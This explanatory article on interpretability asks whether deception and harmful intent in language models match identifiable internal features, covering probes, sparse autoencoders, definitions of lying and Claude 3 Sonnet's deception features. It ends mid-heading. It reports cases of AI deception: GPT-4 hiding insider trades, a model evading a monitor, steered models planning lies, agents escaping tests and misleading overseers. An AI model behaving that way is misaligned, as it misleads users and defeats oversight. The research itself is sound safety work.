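# Whether Deception and Harmful Intent Correspond to Identifiable Features Inside AI Models

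## What does it mean to say that deception is a feature inside a model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network produces its output by examining the numbers inside it. One of its founding hopes is that if a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) were deceiving people or planning harm, researchers could detect this by finding a particular component inside it. A lie and an honest mistake can consist of exactly the same words, so nobody can tell them apart by reading the output, but the computations that produced them presumably differ.

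### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. For each token it holds a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result from this vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the result to the vector. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one piece of text.

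A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own computation, that the activations represent, such as the text being in Arabic or a noun being plural. Most researchers take a feature to be a direction, a fixed vector in the space of activations, and measure the feature's strength by how far an activation extends along it. Some of the evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors with which models represent single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote the idea as a sum. If two features are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, and their directions are W₁ and W₂, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. On this view, a model may need a complicated computation to decide whether a text is in Arabic, but it stores the answer simply, as the activation's extent along one direction.

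A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations to predict a label such as honest or deceptive. Imagine a model whose activations contain three numbers (real ones contain thousands). Over a batch of honest answers the average activation is (1.0, 5.0, 0.6), and over a batch of deceptive answers it is (1.6, 5.0, 1.4). The crudest way to build a probe is to subtract one average from the other:

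(1.6, 5.0, 1.4) − (1.0, 5.0, 0.6) = (0.6, 0, 0.8)

That is the probe's direction. Now a new answer comes in, with the activation (2, 5, 1). Its score is the dot product of the two vectors, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up:

2 × 0.6 + 5 × 0 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0

The middle number is the largest in the activation but contributes nothing to the score, because it was the same for honest and deceptive answers. The probe compares the score with a threshold, and at a threshold of 1.5 it flags this answer as deceptive.

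Suppose the researchers try the probe on six new answers. The three honest ones score 0.4, 1.1 and 1.8, and the three deceptive ones score 1.3, 2.0 and 2.9. At a threshold of 1.5, the probe flags two of the deceptive answers, misses the one at 1.3 and wrongly flags the honest one at 1.8. Lowering the threshold to 1.2 flags all three deceptive answers, but the honest one at 1.8 is still flagged. Raising it to 1.9 fixes that error but still misses the deceptive answer at 1.3. No threshold sorts all six correctly, because one honest answer scores higher than one of the deceptive ones.

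AUROC measures the probe's performance without requiring a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores above a randomly chosen honest one. Three deceptive and three honest scores make nine pairs. The deceptive score of 1.3 is higher than two of the honest scores, and 2.0 and 2.9 are each higher than all three, so the deceptive answer scores higher in 8 of the 9 pairs and the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1.0, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score honest answers above deceptive ones.

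Researchers can also steer a model, which means adding, strengthening or removing a direction while the model runs. Removing the direction from the activation (2, 5, 1) means subtracting 2.0 × (0.6, 0, 0.8), which leaves (0.8, 5, −0.6), with a score of zero. The model continues from the altered numbers, and the researchers check whether its answer changes.

### Listing features that nobody has labelled

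A probe can find only the concepts that researchers have chosen to label. Checking a model for dangers in general would require a list of all its features. Neurons, the individual units in some of a model's layers, mostly can't serve as that list in language models, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2023) describes a neuron that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web-server requests and Korean text.

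Elhage and colleagues had proposed an explanation called superposition. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. They trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were frequently present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, it could store more of them, but the stored features interfered with one another. If five directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at 0.31 along each neighbouring direction, as if those features were faintly present too. Along the two far directions it registers at −0.81. A unit that sets negative values to zero removes the −0.81, and a small negative offset reduces the 0.31. This works as long as few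 features are present at once.

This means that a lie-detection probe pointing exactly along a deception direction would still pick up traces of unrelated features. How bad the problem is depends on the method used to read the features. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), theoretical models imply that a single linear map can read back every combination of active features only if the layer's width grows nearly with the square of the number of active features. They also imply that sparse optimisation, which takes more computation to search for the few features that best account for an activation, can work with a width proportional to that number.

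The usual tool for finding features without labels is a sparse autoencoder. This small network takes an activation and rewrites it as a weighted sum of directions from a long learned list:

activation ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a feature's direction, and each f measures how strongly that feature is active. Training pushes the sum towards the original activation and penalises the network for using many features, so nearly all the f's are zero for any given token. People or other language models then read the texts on which a feature is most active and name it. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons and learned lists of 512 to 131,072 features from 8 billion activations. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with up to 34 million features,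 some of which concern deception. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token. The reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% may lie outside the list, and Templeton and colleagues described their set of features as incomplete.

Features also affect one another. A circuit is a set of features and the connections through which they perform a computation together. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, an online commentary, gives the example of a cat feature that becomes active only if features for whiskers, a tail and triangular ears are all active in earlier layers.

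### The premise and where it came from

In its strongest form, the premise is that all of a model's deception runs through an identifiable feature or circuit that is active when, and only when, the model deceives. If so, anyone who lists the model's features and finds this one absent or inactive has shown that the model is safe in that respect. The idea grew out of work by Chris Olah and his colleagues at Anthropic. Elhage and colleagues, including Olah, wanted grounds for confidence that a model would never "deliberately deceive", and thought that listing all its features would be a significant step towards showing that certain circuits do not exist. In his informal note *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) aimed at claims such as "a model will never lie" and called the route to them "a vague, highly speculative idea". The approach became known as enumerative safety, which *Sparse Autoencoders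 Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes as an "ambitious dream" of a complete list of features that guarantees the absence of dangerous behaviours such as deception.

Elhage and colleagues, who originated the idea, were more careful than its strong form suggests. They noted that "there is no deceptive behaviour feature" is not quite the statement they wanted, because a model that has to represent the world will also represent its unsavoury parts. They hoped instead for statements like "no deceptive behaviour feature takes part in circuits X, Y and Z".

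Even that weaker hope depends on an assumption about how models represent things. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes two versions of this assumption. The first, that models represent many things as directions, is now well supported. He argues that the second, that everything a model does comes down to interpretable directions, is much more speculative. A full list of features would fully explain a model only if the second version held. Smith gives the example of a chess network, which can move its knights correctly without a feature for the rule about knights, because a collection of circuits and heuristics may produce legal moves. A model could perhaps deceive in the same way, without any feature for deception.

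### Five claims in one

The premise runs together five claims that need separate evidence.

| Claim | What it asserts | How researchers can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The model has a feature for deception | Find a direction that represents deception |
| Sensitivity | The feature is active whenever the model deceives | Collect deceptive cases and count the misses |
| Specificity | The feature is active only then | Collect other cases and count the false alarms |
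| Causation | The feature helps to bring the deception about | Strengthen or remove it and watch the behaviour |
| Necessity | The model could not deceive without it | Remove it and search for any remaining way to deceive |

Bricken and colleagues ran such checks on a feature for Arabic script, an easy case because Unicode settles which tokens count as Arabic. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 98% where the feature was strongly active and 25% where it was barely active. Its sensitivity was less consistent. In a sample of text, the feature missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic "the", and a different Arabic feature was active in exactly those places. Subtracting the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, which is evidence of causation. The autoencoder had learned only from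 activations, not from the model's output, so this test was independent of how the researchers had found the feature. They did not test whether the feature was necessary, and the presence of several other Arabic features gives some reason to doubt that it was.

Deception has no character table to settle the right answer, and it is easier for some of the claims about it to be true while others are false. For example, a language model might answer enquiries for a letting agency. A prospective tenant asks whether a flat has damp, and the model replies that there is none, although the survey in its files reports damp.

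Researchers might have found a deception feature in this model that is strongly active on novels about swindlers and news reports about fraud, yet inactive while the model writes its reply about the damp. The feature would exist but would not be sensitive. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into their own deception features because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. Features that seem to have the right meaning can also miss relevant texts. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts closely resembling those that activated a given feature, then counted how many of the new texts activated it too. Of 1,347 features with a clear interpretation, only 82 (about 6%) responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. Poor imitations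 don't explain these failures. Human raters, who did not know which texts were which, found 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of further real examples. Average sensitivity also fell as the autoencoders grew, which is a problem for a strategy that relies on ever longer lists of features.

A feature could instead be active during the reply about the damp and during every other lie the model tells, and also when it writes a spy story, helps to plan a surprise party or warns a tenant about a rental scam. It would be sensitive without being specific. (A feature active on every token in existence would never miss a lie.)

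Even if a feature is active whenever the model lies and at no other time, it may be a by-product that doesn't cause the lying. A car's brake light comes on whenever the driver brakes, but unscrewing the bulb doesn't affect the brakes. Similarly, researchers could remove the feature and find that the model still lies. Probes are especially prone to this problem, as an example of Olah's from image recognition shows. In a vision model, the layers just before the dog-head detector contain detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A linear probe on one of these layers will appear to find a dog detector, because the parts predict the whole so well, but the layer doesn't have one yet. A probe for lying could likewise combine several signs that accompany lying, even though the model itself doesn't combine them that way.

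A feature can cause deception without being necessary for it. Suppose removing the feature stops the model from denying the damp, but it now answers the same question by saying that the agency repainted the walls last month. This is true, but it leaves the tenant with the same false belief, so the model can still deceive without the feature.

Sensitivity and necessity are easy to confuse, since both seem to rule out deception without the feature. Sensitivity concerns the deceptions that actually occur, and researchers estimate it from the cases they can collect. Necessity also covers what the model could do, including with prompts nobody has tried or with the feature removed. A feature can be necessary for deception without being harmful in itself. For example, a model probably cannot deceive a person without some representation of what that person believes, and it needs the same representation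 to teach.

### What an alarm needs and what a guarantee needs

Which of the claims matter depends on what people want to do with the feature. An alarm that alerts someone when a model seems to be deceiving needs only sensitivity and specificity, so the feature doesn't have to cause the deception. The specificity may need to be very high, though, because deception may be rare. If 100 of a model's 100,000 replies are deceptive, an alarm that catches 99% of the deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones will go off 1,098 times, and 999 of those will be false alarms. AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't take into account how rare deception is.

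Correcting a model by suppressing a feature works only if the feature causes the deception. Guaranteeing that the model will not deceive requires that it cannot deceive without the feature, and if the guarantee rests on a list of features, the list must be complete enough to rule out a second feature that does the same job. Elhage and colleagues had this kind of guarantee in mind in 2022, but much of the field has since backed away from it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to narrower problems on which it can measure progress. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with the team's Neel Nanda, summed up Nanda's view of the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead". Using features as alarms for deception has fared better. In a survey of the field's methods, the blog Astral Codex Ten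 wrote that linear probes "remain a workhorse" and noted that a probe may miss contexts its builders did not think of.

Deception might not correspond to a single feature that researchers can recognise, for three reasons. A model might assemble a deceptive plan from individually harmless steps, such as planning, tracking what people know and choosing words, which is the concern behind an argument known as deep deceptiveness. The intent might instead be spread thinly over many directions, or form only in a particular context, so that researchers who look for a single feature beforehand find nothing. Or an advanced system might deceive using concepts that have no counterpart in human writing, in which case the feature could exist and even appear in a list of the model's features, but a person reading the list would not recognise it.

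## When does a language model count as deceiving or intending harm?

Researchers have to decide which of a model's replies are deceptive before they can train a probe for deception, name a deception feature, or count either one's misses and false alarms.

A letting agency's model might falsely tell a tenant that a flat has no damp for several reasons. It might have misread the survey. It might have read the survey correctly and be following the agency's instruction to deny any damp. It might have been trained on thousands of adverts for dry flats, so that it denies damp whenever anybody asks. Or it might have worked out that the tenant would look elsewhere if she knew. The usual definitions of lying and deception differ on which of these replies count, even though the words are the same each time.

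### Lying, deceiving and deceiving strategically

Many researchers study lying, which they define as asserting something one believes to be false. Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark for testing lie detectors on language models, uses this definition and counts a statement as a lie if the model holds the contrary belief in any context. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, require the model to believe the opposite in the same context where it makes the statement. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, look for what they call knowing falsehoods, and deliberately leave the model's intentions out of the definition. Under their definition, a knowing falsehood can be true. For example, a model that believes a survey reporting damp in a flat, but says the flat is dry, asserts a knowing falsehood even if the survey is wrong.

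These definitions don't cover the reply that the agency repainted the walls last month, which is true but misleading. A common philosophical definition of deception does: to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one does not hold oneself. In 2023 Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues turned this into a formal definition for AI agents, which Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, apply to a small game. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if:

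- S intentionally causes T's decision,
- T believes the proposition, and it is false, and
- S does not believe it.

In the game, S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S chooses whether to defend or retreat. T sees this choice and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if S is weak. S gets 2 points if T doesn't attack, plus 1 point if S defends when strong or retreats when weak. T's best policy is to attack only when S retreats. A weak S therefore gets 1 point for retreating and 2 for defending, so it defends, and T doesn't attack.

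Belief and intention both have behavioural tests. An agent believes something if it acts as though it had observed it to be true, and would act differently if it observed that it was false. By this test, T believes that S is strong, because it holds back and would attack if it could see that S was weak. An agent intends an outcome if it would be willing to choose differently if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. A weak S would retreat and collect 3 points if T were certain not to attack, so it defends in order to prevent the attack. S would defend whatever it observed, so by the first test it believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak. The definition requires the deceiver only to lack the belief it induces, not to believe the opposite, so someone who neither knows nor cares whether a claim is true can deceive with it.

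This definition refers only to behaviour, so a system with any internal structure could meet it. A model that deceives in this sense therefore need not contain a feature for deception.

Safety researchers worry most about strategic deception, which Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define as systematically attempting to cause a false belief in another entity in order to accomplish some outcome. Researchers contrast it with instructed lying, where a model says false things because its prompt tells it to. Smith and colleagues also separate it from simpler deception in animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner believes. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical,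 that suggests a conditioned habit. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, would play differently if she thought her opponent could see her cards. A model that developers have fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog.

Other researchers define deception without mentioning belief or intention. The benchmark *AgentDecept* (2026) counts an AI agent's run as deceptive if the record shows that the agent told the user something materially misleading about the task, its actions or their results. This helps people judge whether they can rely on an agent's reports. But *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows that a program that tosses two coins could meet a definition like this. One coin determines whether the program trades on insider information, and the other determines whether it admits it. A quarter of the time the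 program trades and conceals the fact, but nothing in it selects concealment for its effect on anyone, so it has no deception feature to find.

The definitions give different verdicts on the reply about the repainted walls:

| Term | Conditions | Does the reply about the walls count? |
|---|---|---|
| Lying, or knowing falsehood | The model asserts something that it believes to be false | No |
| Deception | The model intentionally causes someone to believe something false, and does not believe it itself | Yes, if the tenant concludes that there is no damp |
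| Strategic deception | The model tries to cause a false belief because this serves a goal it is pursuing, without being told to | Yes, if the model chose the reply in order to let the flat |
| Behavioural deception | The model tells the user something materially misleading | Yes, whatever the reason for it |

### From beliefs and goals to features

Apart from the behavioural one, these definitions refer to beliefs or goals, whereas a feature is part of a mechanism. Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, argue that researchers have neglected the relation between the two. (Smith is Lewis Smith, who also criticised the assumption that everything a model does comes down to interpretable directions.)

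Angelou and Smith begin with the point that strategic deception is an intentional description. Calling a system deceptive treats it as an agent whose actions depend on its beliefs, including its beliefs about what others believe. They take no position on whether models really have beliefs, and their argument requires only that describing models this way helps to predict them. Interpretability research instead produces what they call algorithmic descriptions, which cover which features are active and how the model computes one from another. Detecting deception from a model's features therefore requires a way to connect the algorithmic description to the intentional one.

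The most convenient bridge would be what they call a simple correspondence, where one variable inside the model stands for one belief or intention. The refusal direction, which reliably makes a model refuse a request, is their example. They see little reason to expect this in every case, and describe three alternatives:

- The intentional state may consist of simpler intentional states, which divide further until they reach parts that do correspond to features.
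- Several overlapping mechanisms may implement the same belief, and which one operates may depend on how somebody words the question.
- The state may exist only in the behaviour of the whole system. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off, and patterns called gliders travel across the grid although no rule mentions them.

Angelou and Smith illustrate the last possibility with an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories, then asks where the university is. Looking for the component that is a model's deceptiveness might be the same sort of mistake. They conclude that even many more interpretability results would probably not produce a reliable deception detector unless researchers also worked out how the two kinds of description relate.

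They suggest breaking strategic deception down into the capacities it probably requires, and looking for each one inside the model:

- A model of the world, from which it can predict the consequences of its actions. The predictions needn't be right.
- A model of itself, including how it was trained and whether it is now in training, in a test or in use.
- A model of the user. The letting agency's model has to represent what the tenant knows and what she will conclude from its answer.
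- Long-term goal-directedness, which might rest on memory or on reasoning about what copies of itself will do later.
- Hidden reasoning, at least where the operators read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer.

Researchers can study these capacities without waiting for a model to scheme, because models already have them to some degree. But honest tasks such as teaching also use many of them, so finding one in use would not show that the model was deceiving anyone.

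In the comments on the post, one reader objected that interpretability tools can already sometimes detect a model saying one thing while believing another. The reader argued for a partial detector, on the grounds that beliefs such as "Paris is the capital of France" seem to have simple correspondences inside the model. If so, researchers could detect when a model asserts the opposite of what it believes, which would catch all intentional lying, including strategic deception. Smith agreed that the plan was worth pursuing but doubted two of its steps. Simple correspondences may exist for fixed facts but not for claims such as "this safeguard is adequate", which a model has to work out on the spot. A model may also say whatever the listener wants to hear, regardless of whether it is true, which is misleading but isn't lying.

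Another commenter thought that partial solutions would have great practical value. Smith conceded that the post may have been overconfident, and that it might be possible to train a probe on examples of bad behaviour without solving the general problem. He added that this would still require a definition of the behaviour, and that lying is defined in terms of belief.

If the aim is an alarm for lying, the commenters seem to me to have the stronger argument, because a probe can be useful even if it only detects something that accompanies lying.

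Cooney and colleagues call this the weak hope for lie detectors. Their strong hope is for claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability", which need the bridge that Angelou and Smith say is missing.

### How researchers establish what a model believes

Smith and colleagues take a pragmatic view of belief, in which a model believes something to the extent that assuming it does helps people predict its behaviour. Some philosophers hold instead that a believer must contain an internal structure that represents the proposition. On the pragmatic view, such a structure may be sufficient for belief but isn't necessary, so a model could believe that the flat is damp without having any feature that represents this.

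Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether the pragmatic view fits language models. They gave models cases with an unknown yes-or-no answer, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease or whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf. They used 500 cases in each of three subject areas and asked for 16 different outputs per case, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They tried to explain all the outputs for a case by a single number, the model's degree of belief. For the most capable models, they could infer this number from some of the outputs and use it to rank the others correctly 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. The test covers only models answering in earnest about one uncertain fact. The beliefs also shifted as a model reasoned, so a belief may belong to a particular conversation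 rather than to the model as a whole.

To decide whether an answer is a lie, researchers usually ask the model the same question when it has no reason to lie, and assume that it keeps the same belief under pressure. Cooney and colleagues built a set of lies this way by keeping only the trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then asking them again with prompts that encouraged lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept this as one of three kinds of evidence for what a model believes. Another is information in the context. If the survey in the letting agency's files reports damp, for example, they assume that the model believes it. The third is that the model could not have done well on its training data without learning the fact.

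When the context shows whether a statement is a lie, anyone can label it by reading the transcript. Otherwise the label depends on the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one had the goal, so the same words were a lie only when that model said them.

A belief that a model holds in one context may not carry over to another. Language models readily play roles, and many tests of deception put them in a fictional scenario. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who has to reassure the President about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a lie, but surrounded it with descriptions of the agent's posture and voice, as if writing a story. Smith and colleagues doubt that it was trying to deceive anyone. They asked several models how likely such prompts were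 to occur in real use, and most judged them much less plausible than real users' prompts.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, and then found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They think the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case its claim to be Qwen was sincere. A researcher who compared that claim with the answer Gemini gives without the prompt would have labelled the claim a lie.

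Sometimes a model has no earlier belief for its answer to contradict. Shkolnikov considers a game in which a user asks a model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Suppose the model always picks its most probable next token until the user asks for the number, and only the final answer involves chance. Every run is then in the same state before the final answer, but the answer may be 7 in one run and 3 in another, so the model hadn't chosen either number beforehand. If a model gives different answers at different points in a conversation, this may be only because the new questions changed its state.

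It is also unclear whether models trained to lie are deceiving anyone. If developers fine-tune a model to say that the sky is green, it may come to believe this, or it may learn the sentence as a reflex without any sense of saying something false. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known bad trait, and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One test used models trained to assume the user's gender while denying that they know it. The models were given tasks that depend on gender without mentioning it, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where a woman would write *allée* and a man *allé*. An earlier model that was supposed to believe the user was female assumed a man 23% of the time. A model from Liars' Bench that was supposed to believe the user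 was male assumed so only 49% of the time.

Cooney and colleagues trained new models whose written reasoning states the hidden belief. The models used the intended gender in 60% of cases with one base model and 78% with a newer one. Several detectors that had done well on instructed lies did much worse on these models.

Checking beliefs in this way is also circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. To prove that a model is lying, researchers need some method of detecting that it believes otherwise. They can therefore verify only lies that some method can detect, and a test built from those lies may leave out the best-hidden ones.

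### Why clear examples of strategic deception are scarce

Even when researchers know that a model has said something it believes to be false, they may not know why. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications for a second model, which made the decision. Training rewarded the first model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past a monitor. It might have planned this to hide what it was doing, or it might only have acquired a habit of describing some nationalities harshly. The outputs fit both explanations, but Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely.

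People can usually guess an animal's motive. A hungry animal wants food, so its actions reveal where it believes the food is. Researchers are unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, so its actions are much harder to interpret. In a pure conversation, the model acts only by producing text, so there may be no other behavior to compare with what it says.

Experiments can narrow down the explanations. In one test, GPT-4 played a trader who received an insider tip. It often traded on the tip and then hid this from its manager. Shkolnikov proposes comparing two false reports, one denying a trade that took place, which protects the gains, and one admitting to a trade that didn't, which brings no advantage. If the model favours only the false report that benefits it, the benefit probably contributes to the choice. In his own experiments with two families of models, he found that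 changing what the recipient knew could change how strongly a model preferred a deceptive answer. In other experiments, behaviour that looked deceptive arose without the mechanism one might have inferred.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways round the shortage of examples. One is to study knowing falsehoods instead, which are easier to produce, though researchers still have to establish what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this with 163,016 transcripts, about half of which contain falsehoods. The labels depend on the context, and based on another model's review, they estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. The transcripts are less realistic, however, because most of the lies come from artificial set-ups and the models they later probed wrote almost none of the text.

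Researchers can also label deception by reading the model's chain of thought. A written plan to mislead someone makes the label unambiguous, but researchers will mislabel as honest any model that deceives without writing down its plan. A detector that does well on these labels may only be detecting the written plan. Smith and colleagues also discuss training a detector on simple lies and hoping that it generalises. They leave open whether this works, but argue that nobody can check without reliable examples of strategic deception.

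In 2025 Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that models did not yet deceive strategically in natural settings, where researchers have not set up the deception. By October 2026 Hollinsworth and colleagues cited several incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments, broken into companies' systems and tried to mislead people, apparently knowing that their overseers would object. An agent's actions are better evidence of its beliefs than conversation alone. But the incidents still have many possible explanations, and labelling each one as deception requires ruling out habit, misunderstanding and role-play.

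### Three meanings of harmful intent

"Harmful intent" can mean a user's harmful purpose, a model's recognition that a request is harmful, or a model's own harmful goal.

If a fraudster asks a model to write an advert for a flat that doesn't exist, the aim of deceiving tenants belongs to the fraudster, as Shkolnikov argues, unless the model itself chooses misleading behaviour because of the effect it will have. If the model has no way of knowing about the fraud, nothing inside it could reveal the fraudster's purpose.

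A safe model needs to be able to judge whether a request is harmful. A feature that is active whenever somebody asks for help with a rental scam may be what leads the model to decline. The refusal direction is this kind of response to a request, and does not by itself show that a model wants to cause harm.

People fear that a scheming AI will have a harmful goal of its own, but it is hard to say when a goal counts as the model's own. Shkolnikov compares a model that follows a role in its prompt to a person reading a misleading script aloud. The listener is deceived, but the strategy came from whoever wrote the script. The goal's source may not change the damage, but it matters for predicting what the model will do next. A goal supplied by a prompt may disappear when the prompt does, while one acquired in training could reappear in other conversations.

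An early version of a test in Liars' Bench illustrates how a model could deceive without intending harm. A user asks a multiple-choice question about modifying a virus and says that the right answer will allow him to build a bioweapon. A model that recognises his harmful purpose may deliberately give a wrong answer to prevent harm, which would be deception. When Smith and colleagues tried the prompt on Google's Gemma 3, it often chose a wrong answer but then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which suggests that it wasn't trying to deceive him.

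A model can also be harmful without being deceptive. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) does not label a model deceptive if it recommends a harmful action without trying to conceal or misrepresent it. Cooney and colleagues think developers could probably train a model that has harmful goals but isn't aware enough of them to report them, even if it is honest. If asked about its goals, such a model would deny having harmful ones and believe its denial, so even a perfect lie detector would not detect a lie.

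## Which deception-related features have been found in language models?

In Claude, Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find many features that seem to concern deception. A sparse autoencoder doesn't label its features, so researchers have to work out what each one represents. The evidence is mixed on whether the deception-related features are active when the model itself deceives.

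### How a feature gets its name

Feature 1013764 in one of Anthropic's autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet was active on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in a short Python program. It was also active on similar mistakes in two other programming languages, on division by zero and on invalid inputs, but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence. Templeton and colleagues concluded that the feature represents a broad range of errors in code, rather than only Python mistakes or typing errors. When they strengthened the feature on correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they set it far below zero on faulty code, the model predicted the result that the program would have given without the bug.

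A feature's name is therefore a hypothesis, and most names have been tested much less than this. Usually a person or a language model has only read the texts that activate the feature most strongly. Claude wrote most of the labels for the safety-related features that Templeton and colleagues listed.

The researchers had far too many features to read one by one, so they searched by prompt. They gave the model a text about a concept, listed the most active features and read their labels. Many of these features responded to punctuation or particular words. To filter them out, the researchers used sets of prompts and kept only the features active on every example of the concept and on none of the contrasting texts. Claude wrote some of the prompts, including examples of AIs pretending to be good. This search is well suited to finding features that respond to *depictions* of deception.

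Feature names are harder to check for abstract concepts. For four features with simple meanings, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude 3 Opus rated how well about 1,000 texts per feature matched the proposed meaning. Texts that strongly activated a feature matched well, while those that weakly activated it matched less closely. Templeton and colleagues had more trouble measuring sensitivity, which is how reliably a feature activates on texts about its concept, because it is hard to generate an unbiased sample of such texts. For the deception features, they relied mainly on steering and on reading the texts that activated each feature most strongly.

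### The deception features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues published their results in May 2024. The largest of their three autoencoders had 34 million features, but 65% of these were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million that were. They thought it quite likely that their list of features was still orders of magnitude short of complete.

Several of the features have alarming names. The texts that activated them most are more mundane:

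| Label | Some of the texts that activated the feature most strongly |
|---|---|
| Treacherous turns | An online platform that brings in adverts once it dominates; a prosecutor who needn't keep a promise after a confession |
| Biding time or hiding strength | A man who keeps quiet for nearly ten years; a character waiting for the perfect moment for revenge |
| Secrecy or discreetness | Black-ops missions; an anonymous donation to a synagogue; secret court orders |
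| Influence or manipulation | Advice on staying on a boss's radar; the way to a man's heart being through his stomach |

Templeton and colleagues also found features in Claude 3 Sonnet for people misleading others, people lying about what they have done, seeming harmless while being dangerous, betrayal, the desire to seize power, and plots to take over the world. They were not surprised, since the model had surely read many stories of betrayal. The features are good evidence that the model represents deception as a concept, and so for the weakest version of the claim that deception corresponds to identifiable features.

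Some of the features also affect what the model writes. To steer the model, the researchers fixed one feature's strength at a chosen value on every token and left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part that the autoencoder couldn't explain. When they set the secrecy feature to five times the highest value they had seen in ordinary text, the model used a scratchpad, where it reasoned before answering, to plan to lie to the user and keep a secret. This is only limited evidence of causation, because interesting effects usually required values outside the normal range. Values around 100 times the maximum typically made the model write nonsense. The experiment shows that the secrecy direction can push the model towards lying, but not that the model uses this direction when it lies unprompted.

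The researchers also presented a case study of correcting an untruthful answer. They asked the model to forget a word, which it cannot do while the word is still in its context. By default, it claimed to have forgotten. One of the features active just before its answer responds to text about people facing internal conflicts and dilemmas. When the researchers strengthened this feature to twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. Strengthening a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

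In this case, researchers strengthened two features in a single scenario and did not suppress any deception feature. The result therefore doesn't prove that they can switch off a model's lying, although it is sometimes taken that way. The conflict feature was active just before the untruthful answer, yet strengthening it made the model more honest, so its activity alone would have been hard to interpret. It is also unclear whether the original answer was a lie. A person who says "all right, forgotten" is often just being polite, and the model may have been imitating that without any belief about its own memory.

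Templeton and colleagues found a practical advantage in searching without labels, because they wouldn't have predicted that a feature for internal conflict would matter in this case. They also compared seven of their features with steering directions built from one or two examples of each concept and a contrasting text. In five of the seven cases, including secrecy, the feature changed the model's output in a useful way and the direction did not. They noted that directions built from more examples might have done as well or better.

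*Scaling Monosemanticity* warns that knowing about lies differs from lying, and this caution also applies to features that are active when a model describes itself. The researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet questions such as "How are you doing?" and "What's going on in your head?" and looked for features that were active on these questions but not on one about the weather. One feature represented people who insincerely say they are fine. Another represented an AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. The researchers pointed out that a model might use a feature for harmful AI when explaining that it has been trained to be harmless.

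### Features for the topic and features for the act

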